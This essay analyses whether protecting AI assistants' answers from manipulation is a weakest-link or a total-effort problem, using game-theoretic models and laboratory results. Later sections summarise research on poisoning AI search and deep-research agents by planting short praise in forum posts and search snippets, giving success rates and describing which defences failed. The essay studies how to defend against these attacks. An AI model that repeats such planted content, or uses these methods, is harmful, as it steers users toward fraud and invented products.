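# Whether protecting AI answers from manipulation is a weakest-link or a total-effort problem

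## What does it mean to call the security of AI answers a weakest-link or a total-effort problem?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer many questions by searching the web and summarizing what they find. Anyone can write much of the content these assistants read, and people who want to sell, persuade or defraud place content where the assistants will pick it up. Manipulating an AI answer means placing or altering content so that an AI system gives users an answer that serves the manipulator. Resisting manipulation takes money and attention, which could come from the companies that train AI models, the companies that run the products, the websites where the content appears, and the users.

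Economists who study security have several models of how protection depends on the combined efforts of many separate parties. In a total-effort problem, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, while in a weakest-link problem, everyone's protection depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. The models grew out of work on public goods, software and computer networks. Nobody appears to have published work applying them to AI answers, so using them here requires inference.

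### One false phone number

In an invented case, an airline called Corvane cancels a flight, and a passenger wants to talk to a person. A few weeks earlier, a fraudster opened an account on a travel forum and posted a tidy question-and-answer text titled "How to reach a live agent at Corvane". The phone number in it connects to the fraudster's call centre. The forum accepts posts from new accounts, and the post went up within minutes.

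The passenger asks an AI assistant for Corvane's number. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow in products of this kind. Software rewrites the question into search terms, and a search system fetches candidate pages. A program called a reranker then scores the pages for relevance and credibility and narrows them down. Finally, a language model writes a single answer from the remaining passages and adds citations. The forum post matches the passenger's question almost word for word, so the reranker keeps it, and the model writes that Corvane's agents are available at this number day and night. The passenger sees one confident sentence, where an older search engine would have shown a page of links to compare. He calls the number and reads out his card details.

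The airline is fictional, but Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes the same sequence in the summaries that Google places above its search results. Gizmodo notes that con artists had planted fake numbers in ordinary search results for years before they moved on to chatbots.

Four parties could have stopped the fraud.

The forum is the publishing site, where outsiders can post content that AI systems later read. Its operator could have held the new account's post for review, or searched for the same text and number on other sites. Few operators do much of this before a post appears. When Liu and colleagues tried to post on 22 such sites, 18 had either no visible review delay or a delay of only minutes. Moderators also check posts against the forum's own rules, and a helpful-looking note about an airline's phone line may not break any of them.

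The answer platform, the company that runs the product in which the model searches and answers, controls which pages reach the model. It could have taken customer-service numbers only from a verified business directory, or given less weight to recent posts from sites that anyone can join. Liu and colleagues suggest measures like the second, along with a cap on how much any single site contributes to an answer. They tested none of these measures, and they warn that a cap could worsen answers to narrow questions for which one specialised site is the best source.

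The model developer trains the underlying model and is sometimes the same company as the answer platform. It could have trained the model to treat a phone number found only in a forum post as unconfirmed and to send the passenger to the airline's website.

Finally, the user could have gone to that website unprompted, as AARP, the American organisation for older people, advises. But its own expert concedes that people who look up such a number are usually "anxious, nervous and working quickly". The check can also fail. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reports on a traveller who first tried the number on her tickets, which was dead, and the airline's chat, where the queue did not move for over an hour. She then called a scam line that Google displayed.

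The fraudster's post had to get past each of these layers of defence: moderation, source filtering, the model's judgement and the user's check. The post took one route to an answer, through a page that the assistant retrieved. Other routes run through training data and through the memory that some assistants keep between conversations.

In the Corvane case, the passenger loses his money, while the forum, the platform and the developer lose at most a little reputation. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, two computer scientists at Cambridge, wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially prone to fail when the person who guards them is not the person who suffers from the failure.

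### Integrity, not secrecy

The fraudster didn't break into any system, steal data from Corvane or touch the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to Liu and colleagues, a manipulator needs no access to the weights, the search index or the ranking code. Some patience and an ordinary account on a site that the answer platform already tends to cite are enough. Even if the developer guarded its weights perfectly, the passenger would still call the wrong number.

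Protecting an AI answer means protecting its integrity, so that nobody with a hidden interest can distort it. Companies used to thinking about intrusions can easily miss this. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that Israeli researchers found active campaigns of planted support numbers against 374 brands, and that most of the affected companies they contacted replied that no one had breached their internal systems. That may well have been accurate, but it didn't help the customers.

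Integrity also differs from accuracy. A model can produce a wrong phone number without anyone having manipulated it. A hotel might also pay for thirty flattering posts so that assistants recommend it, and every sentence in them might be true. This is known in the trade as generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing content so that AI systems cite or repeat it. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer usually shows only the address of the cited page, which does not reveal whether the page came from ordinary marketing or a paid campaign. It is therefore unclear exactly what defenders should resist, though a fraudulent phone number is a clear case.

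### Why one party's effort affects another's

The economist Hal Varian observes in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that a system's reliability often depends on the efforts of many people, which makes reliability a public good. He develops the point for computer systems. People can enjoy a public good without using it up, and nobody can shut them out from it. For example, a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it.

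Some of the work of protecting AI answers has this character. If the forum deletes the false Corvane number, every assistant that reads the forum gives better answers, and the forum can't charge for the improvement. Other work is less public. An answer platform that builds a directory of verified numbers can keep the benefit for its own customers, and may advertise it.

Where the benefit does spread, people are tempted to free ride, which means enjoying protection that others provide while contributing little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example in which Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 to have a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally is going to pay, Bob gains 100 by contributing nothing and only 25 by joining in. If she isn't, he loses 50 by paying for the station alone. Either way,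 he does better to contribute nothing. Sally reasons the same way, so the station never goes on air.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party has reason to change its own choice, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Bob and Sally would both prefer to share the bill, but neither can bring that about alone.

The temptation to free-ride varies along the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that produce it: each group member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a contributor probably gives up more than he gets back, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. A passenger who spots the false number and considers reporting it meets all three, since the report takes ten minutes and protects strangers. But he has a selfish reason to verify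 the number before he calls it. So one party can face a free-rider problem in one task and none in another.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other rules matter in practice, and Varian later applied them to computer security. Varian illustrates these rules with a city's walls.

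Under **total effort**, a single wall defends the city. The chance of holding out depends on the wall's strength, which depends on the sum of the builders' work, regardless of who did which part.

In the **weakest-link** case, the wall's height varies along its length, and the city's safety depends on the lowest point. A builder who raises a stretch that is already high does not make the city safer.

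Under **best shot**, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. One good wall makes the others redundant.

If two parties make efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the probability that the system works rises with *x*₁ + *x*₂ under total effort, with the smaller of the two under weakest link, and with the larger under best shot.

To see how much the rules' results differ, suppose that in the Corvane case the forum makes an effort of 2, the answer platform 6, the developer 5 and the user 1.

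| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection at the start | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| The platform adds 3 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| The user adds 3 instead | 17 | 2 | 6 |

Under total effort, the two additions improve security equally. Under weakest link, the platform's extra work adds nothing, and the user's extra work adds less than it might seem to, because the forum, at 2, is now the lowest. The arithmetic assumes that an hour of a moderator's time and an hour of a machine-learning engineer's time can be measured on the same scale. The models require some such assumption, and it is a strong one for AI answers.

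Anderson and Moore tell a different story, about a medieval city where the citizens stay the same but the rule for their safety changes with how the enemy fights. In a siege, where each family guards its own stretch of wall, safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle the matter by single combat, it depends on the most valiant knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the combined efforts of all the citizens. If that carries over, the rule for AI answers may depend on the kind of manipulation as much as on the makeup of the chain.

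### One product, two rules

A single system can also follow more than one rule at once. Varian notes this in passing, and Anderson and Moore give the example of software. A program's correctness can depend on the minimum effort, because the most careless programmer may introduce a flaw that lets an attacker in. Testing it might depend on the sum of efforts, because every tester has some chance of finding a flaw that the others missed. Since each extra programmer might be the careless one, while each extra tester adds to the total effort, Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers.

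They deduce this from Varian's model and report no measurements of real software teams. Still, it shows how classifying a problem can guide decisions about where to spend, and why a single label may not fit a whole product. An AI assistant has several routes and layers, so it is at least as likely as a piece of software to follow different rules in different parts.

### What depends on the classification

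If protecting AI answers is a total-effort problem, a given amount of protection is equally good whoever supplies it, so the party that can supply it most cheaply should do so. Suppose an answer platform can build a directory of verified airline numbers for less than it would cost ten thousand forums to hire moderators. Then the platform should build it, and the forums are not much at fault for being lax. The platform might not build it voluntarily, though, because in Varian's model the party that ends up doing the work is not necessarily the one that can do it most cheaply.

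If AI answer security is a weakest-link problem, the same directory could be a waste of money. The least careful party determines how secure everyone is, so effort above that party's level adds nothing. It makes more sense to raise that party's effort through a minimum standard or a subsidy. Unlike a walled city, which needs every stretch of its wall, an answer platform can also stop reading a forum that it considers careless, though it then loses whatever was useful there.

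The Corvane case could be a weakest-link, best-shot or total-effort problem. It might look like weakest link across the web as a whole, because the fraudster could try a hundred forums and needed only one with lax moderation. It looks more like best shot along the route the post took, because the post passed through several layers and any one of them could have stopped it alone. If instead each layer catches only some of the planted posts, more effort at any layer lets fewer through, and the case looks more like total effort. Telling these apart requires evidence about which layers actually catch planted content and whether a post that fools one layer tends to fool the next.

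## What do the models predict about who invests, and how much?

In Varian's model, a party decides how much to invest by comparing what a working system is worth to it with what its own effort costs. Party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of it, and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability *P*(*F*). Here *F* is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the efforts, depending on which of Hirshleifer's three rules applies. The party's expected payoff is

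*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

More effort always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before.

An example with invented numbers shows what follows from this. A model developer, an answer platform and the users of an assistant all gain if planted content stays out of the answers:

| | Gain if the system works (*v*) | Cost per unit of effort (*c*) | Benefit-cost ratio (*v*/*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
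| Developer | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Platform | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Users | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The benefit-cost ratio is what a party gains from a secure system divided by its cost per unit of effort. The example treats the users as a single party that acts together, which is a generous assumption. It also assumes that *P*(*F*) = 1 − e^(−*F*), so an attack succeeds with probability e^(−*F*). With no effort (*F* = 0), every attack succeeds. The probability falls to 37% at *F* = 1, 14% at *F* = 2, and 5% at *F* = 3.

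### Total effort: one party pays

A party adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens where *vP*′(*F*) = *c*. Here *P*′ is the extra reliability from one more unit. For this choice of *P*, *P*′(*F*) equals e^(−*F*), which is also the chance that an attack succeeds. So each party wants total effort to rise only until that chance falls to *c*/*v*. The developer would stop at 2/50, or 4%, which takes a total effort of ln 25, about 3.22. The platform would stop at 20% (a total effort of 1.61) and the users at 50% (0.69).

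Once the developer has supplied 3.22, the system is already safer than the platform or the users would make it on their own, so they contribute nothing. The reverse arrangement is unstable. If the platform supplied its 1.61, the developer would still find it worthwhile to add more. The platform would then cut back and the developer would make up the difference, until the platform was contributing nothing. Varian shows that, in general, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio supplies all the effort and the rest free ride, unless two parties have exactly the same ratio.

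In the best outcome for the three parties together, the developer again does all the work, because its cost of 2 per unit is the lowest. The parties' gains add up to 75, so the developer should continue until 75e^(−*F*) = 2, at which point attacks succeed 2.7% of the time. In equilibrium it stops when attacks still succeed 4% of the time, because it ignores the 25 that the other parties stand to gain.

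Varian proves that the equilibrium under total effort always falls short of the optimum. In this example the shortfall is small, even though the platform and the users free ride. After subtracting the cost of effort, the three parties together are left with 65.6 in equilibrium and 65.8 at the optimum. The developer holds two-thirds of the total stake, so the effort that is best for the developer is close to the effort that is best for all three.

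### When the wrong party does the work

If the developer's cost of effort doubles to 4, perhaps because it turns out to be hard to train a model to distrust planted text without making it distrust everything else, its benefit-cost ratio falls to 12.5. That is still well above the platform's 5, so the developer still provides all the effort, but it now stops adding effort when attacks succeed 8% of the time.

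The platform could do the same work for 3 per unit. At the optimum, it would do all the work, and only 4% of attacks would succeed. This would cost the platform 9.7, less than the 10.1 that the developer pays for protection that lets twice as many attacks succeed. In Varian's words, the "wrong" agent exerts the effort. This happens whenever the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio is not the one with the lowest cost, because a party with enough to lose will pay for protection even if another could provide it for less.

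The platform has no reason to step in. It expects to gain 13.8 by free riding, and doing the optimal amount of work would leave it with 4.7, about 9 less. The developer would be better off by about 12 if the platform took over, so a payment of 10 or 11 from the developer would leave both ahead. The model has no such payments, but real companies can sign contracts or merge the two roles. A single company with a stake of 65 and access to both methods would choose the cheaper one and reduce the rate of successful attacks to 4.6%.

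### Who moves first

So far the parties have chosen at the same time. The result can change if one of them commits before the others. For example, the developer might finish training its model before the platform looks at it and decides how much filtering to add.

The developer has two sensible choices. It can supply its full 3.22, which leaves it with 41.6 after costs, or it can supply nothing, in which case the platform will supply 1.61 in its own interest. Attacks would then succeed 20% of the time, and the developer would have an expected gain of 40 without spending anything. Anything between the two is pointless, because a small effort by the developer just replaces effort by the platform. Since 41.6 is more than 40, the developer supplies the effort, as before.

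Suppose the platform's stake rises from 15 to 18, perhaps because it has signed up some corporate customers who would leave after a scandal. If the developer did nothing, the platform would now work until attacks succeeded one time in six. Doing nothing is then worth 41.7 to the developer, slightly more than the 41.6 it gets by investing. So it stops investing, and reliability falls from 96% to 83% even though the platform has more at stake. The developer gains about 0.1, while the platform loses more than 7.

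When the parties choose simultaneously, this can't happen. A threat by the developer to do nothing isn't credible, because with the platform's effort at 1.79, the developer would want to add another 1.43. Moving first makes the threat credible, but this depends on the developer being unable to improve the model later. If the developer can patch the model at any time, and the platform knows this, it is much harder for the developer to commit to doing nothing.

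According to Varian, sequential moves under total effort never produce more reliability than simultaneous ones, and often produce less. If the parties do move in sequence, security is highest when the one with the lower benefit-cost ratio goes first. In the example, that is the platform. It would do nothing, and the developer, seeing this, would supply the full 3.22.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the party with the highest ratio doing everything. This is right for the original numbers, but when the platform's stake is 18, best shot also has an equilibrium in which only the platform invests, even if nobody moves first. If the platform has built a defence that stops five attacks in six, the developer can't top it up, because only the better of the two defences counts. The developer would have to build a complete defence of its own, and it prefers to rely on the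 platform's. *Weak Links, Good Shots (2007)*, a theoretical paper on softer versions of these rules, likewise finds that "better-shot" goods typically have several equilibria.

The attacker can react as well. In a brief extension of the model, Varian sets a single defender against a single attacker and makes reliability depend on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to its stake than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him away. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A fraudster who can post in a forum for free and empty bank accounts has a very low cost relative to his stake. The extension is only a sketch, and it fits poorly with the assumption that each extra unit of defence helps less than the last. Under that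 assumption, each extra unit of attack does more damage than the last, so an attacker should either not attack or attack with everything he has.

### Weakest link: the least interested party sets the level

In the weakest-link model, each party matches the smallest effort among the others, up to the point where it would stop anyway. The users stop at an effort of 0.69, so the platform and the developer stop there too, and attacks succeed half the time. The developer would work hard enough to stop 96% of attacks if the others did the same, but extra effort by the developer alone doesn't stop any more of them. Varian's general result is that the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines reliability.

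At the optimum, all three parties make the same effort. Raising everyone's effort by one unit costs 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 in total, and their combined stake is 75, so they should keep raising it until the probability that an attack succeeds falls to 10/75, or 13.3%.

| | Effort by each party | Attacks that succeed | Combined gains minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, equilibrium | Developer 3.22, others 0 | 4% | 65.6 |
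| Total effort, optimum | Developer 3.62, others 0 | 2.7% | 65.8 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 0.69 each | 50% | 30.6 |
| Weakest link, optimum | 2.01 each | 13.3% | 44.9 |

Varian shows that even a perfectly organised weakest-link system is always less safe than a total-effort system with the same parties, because it needs effort from everyone, including those who are bad at it.

Moving from the equilibrium of 50% to the optimum of 13.3% would be worth about 14 to the three parties together, but it would leave the users worse off. In equilibrium, they come out 1.5 ahead. At the optimum, they would put in effort worth 10.1 and get back 8.7, so they would be better off with no protection. The developer would gain almost 16, easily enough to compensate them. The developer might pay users to be careful, or do more good by making care easier, for instance with a button that checks a phone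 number. Under total effort, the developer would have no such reason to spend money on the users.

The large gap under weakest link comes from the differences between the parties. If the same totals were spread evenly, each party would have a stake of 25 and a cost of 3.33. Each would then want to stop investing once attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time, which is the optimum. Varian finds that weakest link has no shortfall when the parties are identical, provided they settle on the best equilibrium. Total effort would do worse, with attacks succeeding 13.3% of the time in equilibrium against 4.4% at the optimum. So whether selfishness does more harm under weakest link, as is commonly thought, depends on how stakes and costs are distributed. It does the most harm under weakest link when one party has a much smaller stake or a much higher cost than the others, and under total effort when no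 party has a large share of the total stake.

### Adding more parties

Anderson and Moore's advice to hire more testers and fewer programmers is based on what happens as a group grows. In this example, each member gains 10 from a working system, but their costs of effort differ. The table starts with two members, then adds one with a low cost of effort, then one with a high cost. The percentages are again the share of attacks that succeed.

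| Costs of the members | Total effort: equilibrium | Total effort: optimum | Weakest link: best equilibrium | Weakest link: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10% | 3.3% | 30% | 20% |
| 2, 3, 1, 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 50% | 27.5% |

Under total effort, reliability in equilibrium depends only on the member with the lowest cost of effort. A newcomer with a lower cost than everyone else improves reliability, and any other newcomer leaves it unchanged. Under weakest link, reliability depends on the member with the highest cost, so a newcomer can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Varian considers a group whose members are drawn at random from a population. As the group grows, its lowest cost tends to fall and its highest tends to rise, so total-effort systems become more reliable and weakest-link systems become less reliable.

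Both effects come from differences in cost. If all members have the same costs and stakes, adding more members changes neither equilibrium. But under total effort, the optimum rises with each added member because more people benefit from the same work, so the group falls further short of it. Varian notes that Hirshleifer had already found this growing shortfall.

Large groups can also fail because their members misunderstand the problem. In *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags and Johnson consider a network of naive users and one expert. The expert knows that a breach anywhere hurts everybody, while the naive users consider only attacks aimed directly at themselves. Each naive user faces a random risk of such an attack, between 0 and 100%, and protects himself only if that risk multiplied by the loss *L* is at least the cost of protection *b*. When protection is the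 cheapest precaution available, he does so with probability 1 − *b*/*L*. In a network of *N* people, all the naive users protect themselves with probability (1 − *b*/*L*)^(*N*−1).

The expert's protection works only if all the naive users protect themselves too. If protection costs a fifth of the loss, the chance that they all do is 80% with one naive user, 41% with four and 13% with nine, so the expert has less reason to protect herself as their number grows. Her decision not to is rational, though to an observer she looks as careless as the naive users.

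### Many equilibria

The 50% in the three-party example is the best possible equilibrium outcome. If the platform and the users do nothing, any effort by the developer is wasted, so the developer does nothing either. The same is true for each of the others, so zero effort by all three is an equilibrium. Any effort level between zero and 0.69 is also an equilibrium if all three choose it. According to Varian, Hirshleifer identified this range of equilibria, and both economists treat the highest as the likely outcome because everybody prefers it.

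Economists call this a coordination problem, which is different from free riding. In the radio-station example, Bob does better by paying nothing, regardless of what Sally does. Here the developer, the platform and the users are all willing to make an effort of 0.69 if they expect the others to do the same, but they lack confidence in one another. Compared with zero effort, an effort of 0.69 by all three leaves the developer better off by 23.6, the platform by 5.4 and the users by 1.5.

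In theory, the parties can avoid settling on a worse equilibrium by moving in sequence. If the developer visibly makes an effort of 0.69, the platform and the users know that matching it won't be a waste. Varian shows that when two parties move in sequence, only the best of the simultaneous-move equilibria remains. Moving in sequence can therefore only help a weakest-link system, though it can harm a total-effort system, as it did when the developer left the work to the platform.

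It is uncertain how far these results hold under more realistic assumptions. *Weak Links, Good Shots* considers a "weaker-link" rule, under which the smallest efforts matter most but extra effort by others still helps somewhat. That rule gives just one equilibrium, so the multiple equilibria depend on the strict minimum, which few real systems are likely to follow. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, keep the strict minimum but assume that each party knows only its own costs. They again find many equilibria, and even the best is inefficient, although the parties start out in identical positions. Varian's reassuring result for identical parties therefore seems to require that they know a good deal about each other.

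### Minimum-effort games in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested which equilibrium people choose in experiments with groups of 14 to 16 students. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design and results in detail.

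In each round, every student privately picked an effort from 1 to 7. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times his own effort. If everybody picked 7, each got $1.30. If everybody picked 1, each got 70 cents. A student who picked 7 while someone else picked 1 got 10 cents. The students knew these payoffs, could not talk to each other, and learned the group's lowest effort after each round. It was an equilibrium for everybody to pick the same effort, whichever it was, and the equilibrium at 7 was the best for everybody.

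Students in the groups started with widely varying levels of effort, but within ten rounds 72% of them had reached level 1, the lowest level and the worst equilibrium.

The students had understood the game. When the experimenters next made effort free, so that picking 7 carried no risk, 84% of them picked it at once, and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, effort collapsed faster than it had the first time, with 84% of the students dropping to the lowest level within five rounds, even though the group had just worked together at the highest.

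Pairs behaved differently under the same payoffs. When students kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend.

Crawford attributes the collapse to what he calls strategic uncertainty, the players' doubt about what the others will do. Its effect depends strongly on group size, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose you must pick either 7 or 1, and you think each other player is 95% likely to pick 7. Picking 7 gets you $1.30 if everyone else does too and 10 cents otherwise, while picking 1 gets you 70 cents for certain. So 7 is the better bet only if the chance that all the others pick it is more than half. That chance is 95% with one other player but only 49% with 14. In a large group, a small doubt about each person is enough to make the minimum the sensible choice, and the other players can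 work this out too.

The minimum rule seems to be responsible. In related experiments by the same team, which Crawford also describes, groups of nine students were paid according to the group's median effort, so one cautious player couldn't drag down everyone's pay. Nearly all of these groups settled at their starting median.

Later work has mostly confirmed the collapse. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) cites "overwhelming experimental evidence" that players fail to reach the efficient equilibrium in weakest-link games, with rare exceptions. So Varian and Hirshleifer's treatment of the best equilibrium as the natural one looks too hopeful for large groups that act simultaneously. The 50% forecast in the three-party example would then be optimistic, though it may still be reasonable if the three parties deal with each other repeatedly, since they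 are closer to the fixed pairs than to the groups of 15. The same forecast is probably unreasonable for thousands of forums whose moderators have never met.

The order of moves matters in the laboratory as well. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods (1989)* tested all three rules. Subjects behaved much as the theory predicts under every rule when they moved in sequence, but made only partial progress towards the predicted behaviour when they moved simultaneously.

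Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose another solution, in which each player commits to matching the lowest investment among the others. Such a player never invests effort that someone else's neglect will waste, and if everybody adopts the rule, the highest investment becomes possible. They would enforce these commitments with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold the players' deposits and that nobody can change afterwards. But low investment by everybody is also consistent with the rule. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge their commitments by the best consistent outcome, which removes part of the difficulty the students faced. They also assume that all players have identical payoffs. In the three-party example, the users would not want to match any investment above 0.69, however firmly the others committed themselves.

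### A pilot with security decisions

The students in the minimum-effort games could see a table of payoffs, which people making security decisions rarely have. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang tried to get closer to real conditions in a small pilot at Berkeley, reported in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*. Players could spend money on protection, which blocked attacks only as well as the least protected player's did, or on self-insurance, which reduces a player's own loss from a successful attack without making the attack less likely, as a file backup does.

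With this game's parameters, the theory predicts that either everybody chooses the same level of protection and no insurance, or everybody insures fully and nobody protects. The players set two sliders, which they could change at any time during 150 five-second rounds, with an attack about every third round. Nobody told them how many others were in their group, what the others were doing, or that the least protected player would determine everyone's safety.

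None of the three groups converged on either outcome. In the first pair, both players kept changing their settings until the end. One of them often moved both sliders at once, which made it hard to learn what each did. The second pair reached high protection, and few attacks succeeded after round 50, but both players kept paying for a lot of insurance they hardly needed. In the group of three, one player soon settled on low protection and high insurance, and another came close to the same strategy. The third never adapted, even though at least one of the others had low protection from round 30 on, which made much of his own protection useless.

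Seven students playing for twelve and a half minutes can't establish much, and Grossklags and colleagues present the pilot as preparation for a larger study. Still, its conditions resemble those of AI answers in one important way, because a forum moderator doesn't know how carefully an answer platform filters its sources, and a user knows even less. If people in that position don't reach an equilibrium, the models may predict their incentives better than their behaviour. The most important prediction for a chain of unequal parties is that the one with the lowest benefit-cost ratio limits how much everyone else invests. Neither the pilot nor the minimum-effort games test this, because all the players in each faced the same costs and had the same amount to lose.

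## How are AI answers manipulated, and whose defences fail?

Varian's model treats a party's effort as a single number. In practice, moderation, source filtering and a sceptical AI model each help more against some routes of manipulation than others. Researchers know more about manipulation through retrieved pages than through the other two routes, training data and stored memory.

### Thirteen words in a search result

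Deep-research agents run many web searches for a single question and then write a long report with citations. They ought to be hard to manipulate, since one bad page among so many should have little effect. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this on three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

They used 176 questions, grouped by topic into 11 clusters, such as brunch in Detroit, cancelling an Amazon subscription and choosing a cryptocurrency. They picked topics on which people value strangers' advice and manipulation could be profitable, so the results aren't representative of questions in general.

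The team first ran the agents without interfering. User-generated pages, mostly from Reddit, made up 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved, and the same pages appeared repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about two vacuum cleaners. A manipulator therefore doesn't have to predict how users will phrase a question, because one page can reach many users who phrase it differently.

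The team used software to intercept search results on their way to the agent, and didn't post anything online. Only when the results included the chosen page did the software add about 13 words of praise for an invented business or product to that page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine displays. Asked about Mexican food near Austin, one agent wrote a report that described a nonexistent restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited Reddit.

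Two things have to happen for the invented name to appear in a report. The search must return the altered snippet, which Zhang and colleagues call exposure, and the agent must then use it. In their runs, the name never appeared without exposure, so

*P*(mention) = *P*(exposure) × *P*(mention given exposure).

| | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
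| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, supplement questions | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

The middle column's range of 38–51% is calculated only from reports for which the altered snippet had reached the agent, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all generated reports. Over all reports, the rate was 22–37%. Altering three pages instead of one raised that rate to 33–46%, mainly because the agents were more likely to come across at least one altered page.

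The last row comes from a later experiment. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying this on them. The team then collected 460 questions from such communities, most of them about substances that American regulators have not approved, and planted praise for a compound that doesn't exist. The compound appeared in 46 reports. The questions were more varied than those in the main experiment, so a single page reached fewer of them, but when the agent received the snippet, it used it almost as often as before.

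A mention can be weak. In one example, the report said only that some dissatisfied users had switched to the invented compound. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might be harder to fool. But the manipulators in this simulation, unlike real ones, could not react when an attempt failed.

### Which defences did the work?

Exposure depends on the search engine and on which sources the answer platform accepts, while the mention rate depends on the model and on how the platform's software prepares the text for it. Halving either factor would halve the overall rate if the other stayed the same, but the other may change. For example, if a source filter mainly removes clumsy posts that the model would have ignored anyway, the mention rate among the remaining, more persuasive posts will be higher.

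Zhang and colleagues' rates leave out a third factor, the chance that a planted post survives moderation. Their simulation in effect set this chance to 100%, and they say they didn't measure how long such posts last. The rates therefore apply only to manipulators whose posts have survived the publishing site's moderation.

Answer platforms differ widely in how much user-generated content they cite. The team also put the 176 questions to two commercial agents, without attacking them. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages, while OpenAI Deep Research took only 0.4%, or three citations. A platform can apparently do without most of this material, although an agent may read pages that it never cites.

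To test what happens when a platform drops the material altogether, the team blocked eight sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM. This stops attacks through those sites, but not through other sites where anyone can write. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it worked from 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A language model graded the reports on a five-point scale, and their average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

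Blocking lowered measured quality by only 0.04 points, which is hardly the damage that the paper's abstract describes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since somebody who wants to know how hard it is to cancel a broadband contract may learn more from fifty angry customers than from the company's help page. But it means we still don't know how much blocking harms answers, which a platform needs to know before deciding whether to block.

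Finer filters did worse. One common method looks for text that a language model rates as improbable, because some earlier attacks produced garbled passages. Here the planted sentences were more fluent than the genuine comments, so such a filter would remove the genuine comments and keep the planted ones. Filtering out unusually fluent text would not help much either. Given one planted and one genuine snippet, the best of three detectors would identify the planted one about two times in three.

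The team also compared finished reports and found that a manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on different questions resembled each other. This is a weak test, because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, but it shows that the manipulation changes little else in the report. A real platform would also have no clean copy for comparison.

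An obvious defence is to have a language model judge each snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would require 7–11% more model calls if it covered only user-generated pages, and 33–61% more if it covered everything. They did not test how much manipulation it would catch.

The model's resistance varied by topic. Once exposed, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical about unknown coins. If so, developers can train some caution into a model, at least on subjects with a reputation for fraud. All three agents used the same model, so the differences between them must have another cause. OmniThink did best, apparently because it passes on only the few passages most similar to the topic, a choice made by whoever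 builds the product around the model.

### Posting on the live web

Liu and colleagues tested the step that the simulation skipped, by publishing real posts and waiting to see which assistants picked them up.

They first mapped which sites the assistants cite. In March 2026, they put 120 questions to ten answer platforms, six mainly serving the Chinese-language web and four the English-language web, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Each platform's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% of its citations, on DeepSeek, and 70.8%, on Baidu's Wenxin. Wenxin also took 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on the other platforms.

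The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites linked to frequently cited sources. The barriers to both were low or medium on 15 of them. The others were stricter. For example, Reddit expects new users to earn a reputation first, and Yahoo takes articles only from partner media.

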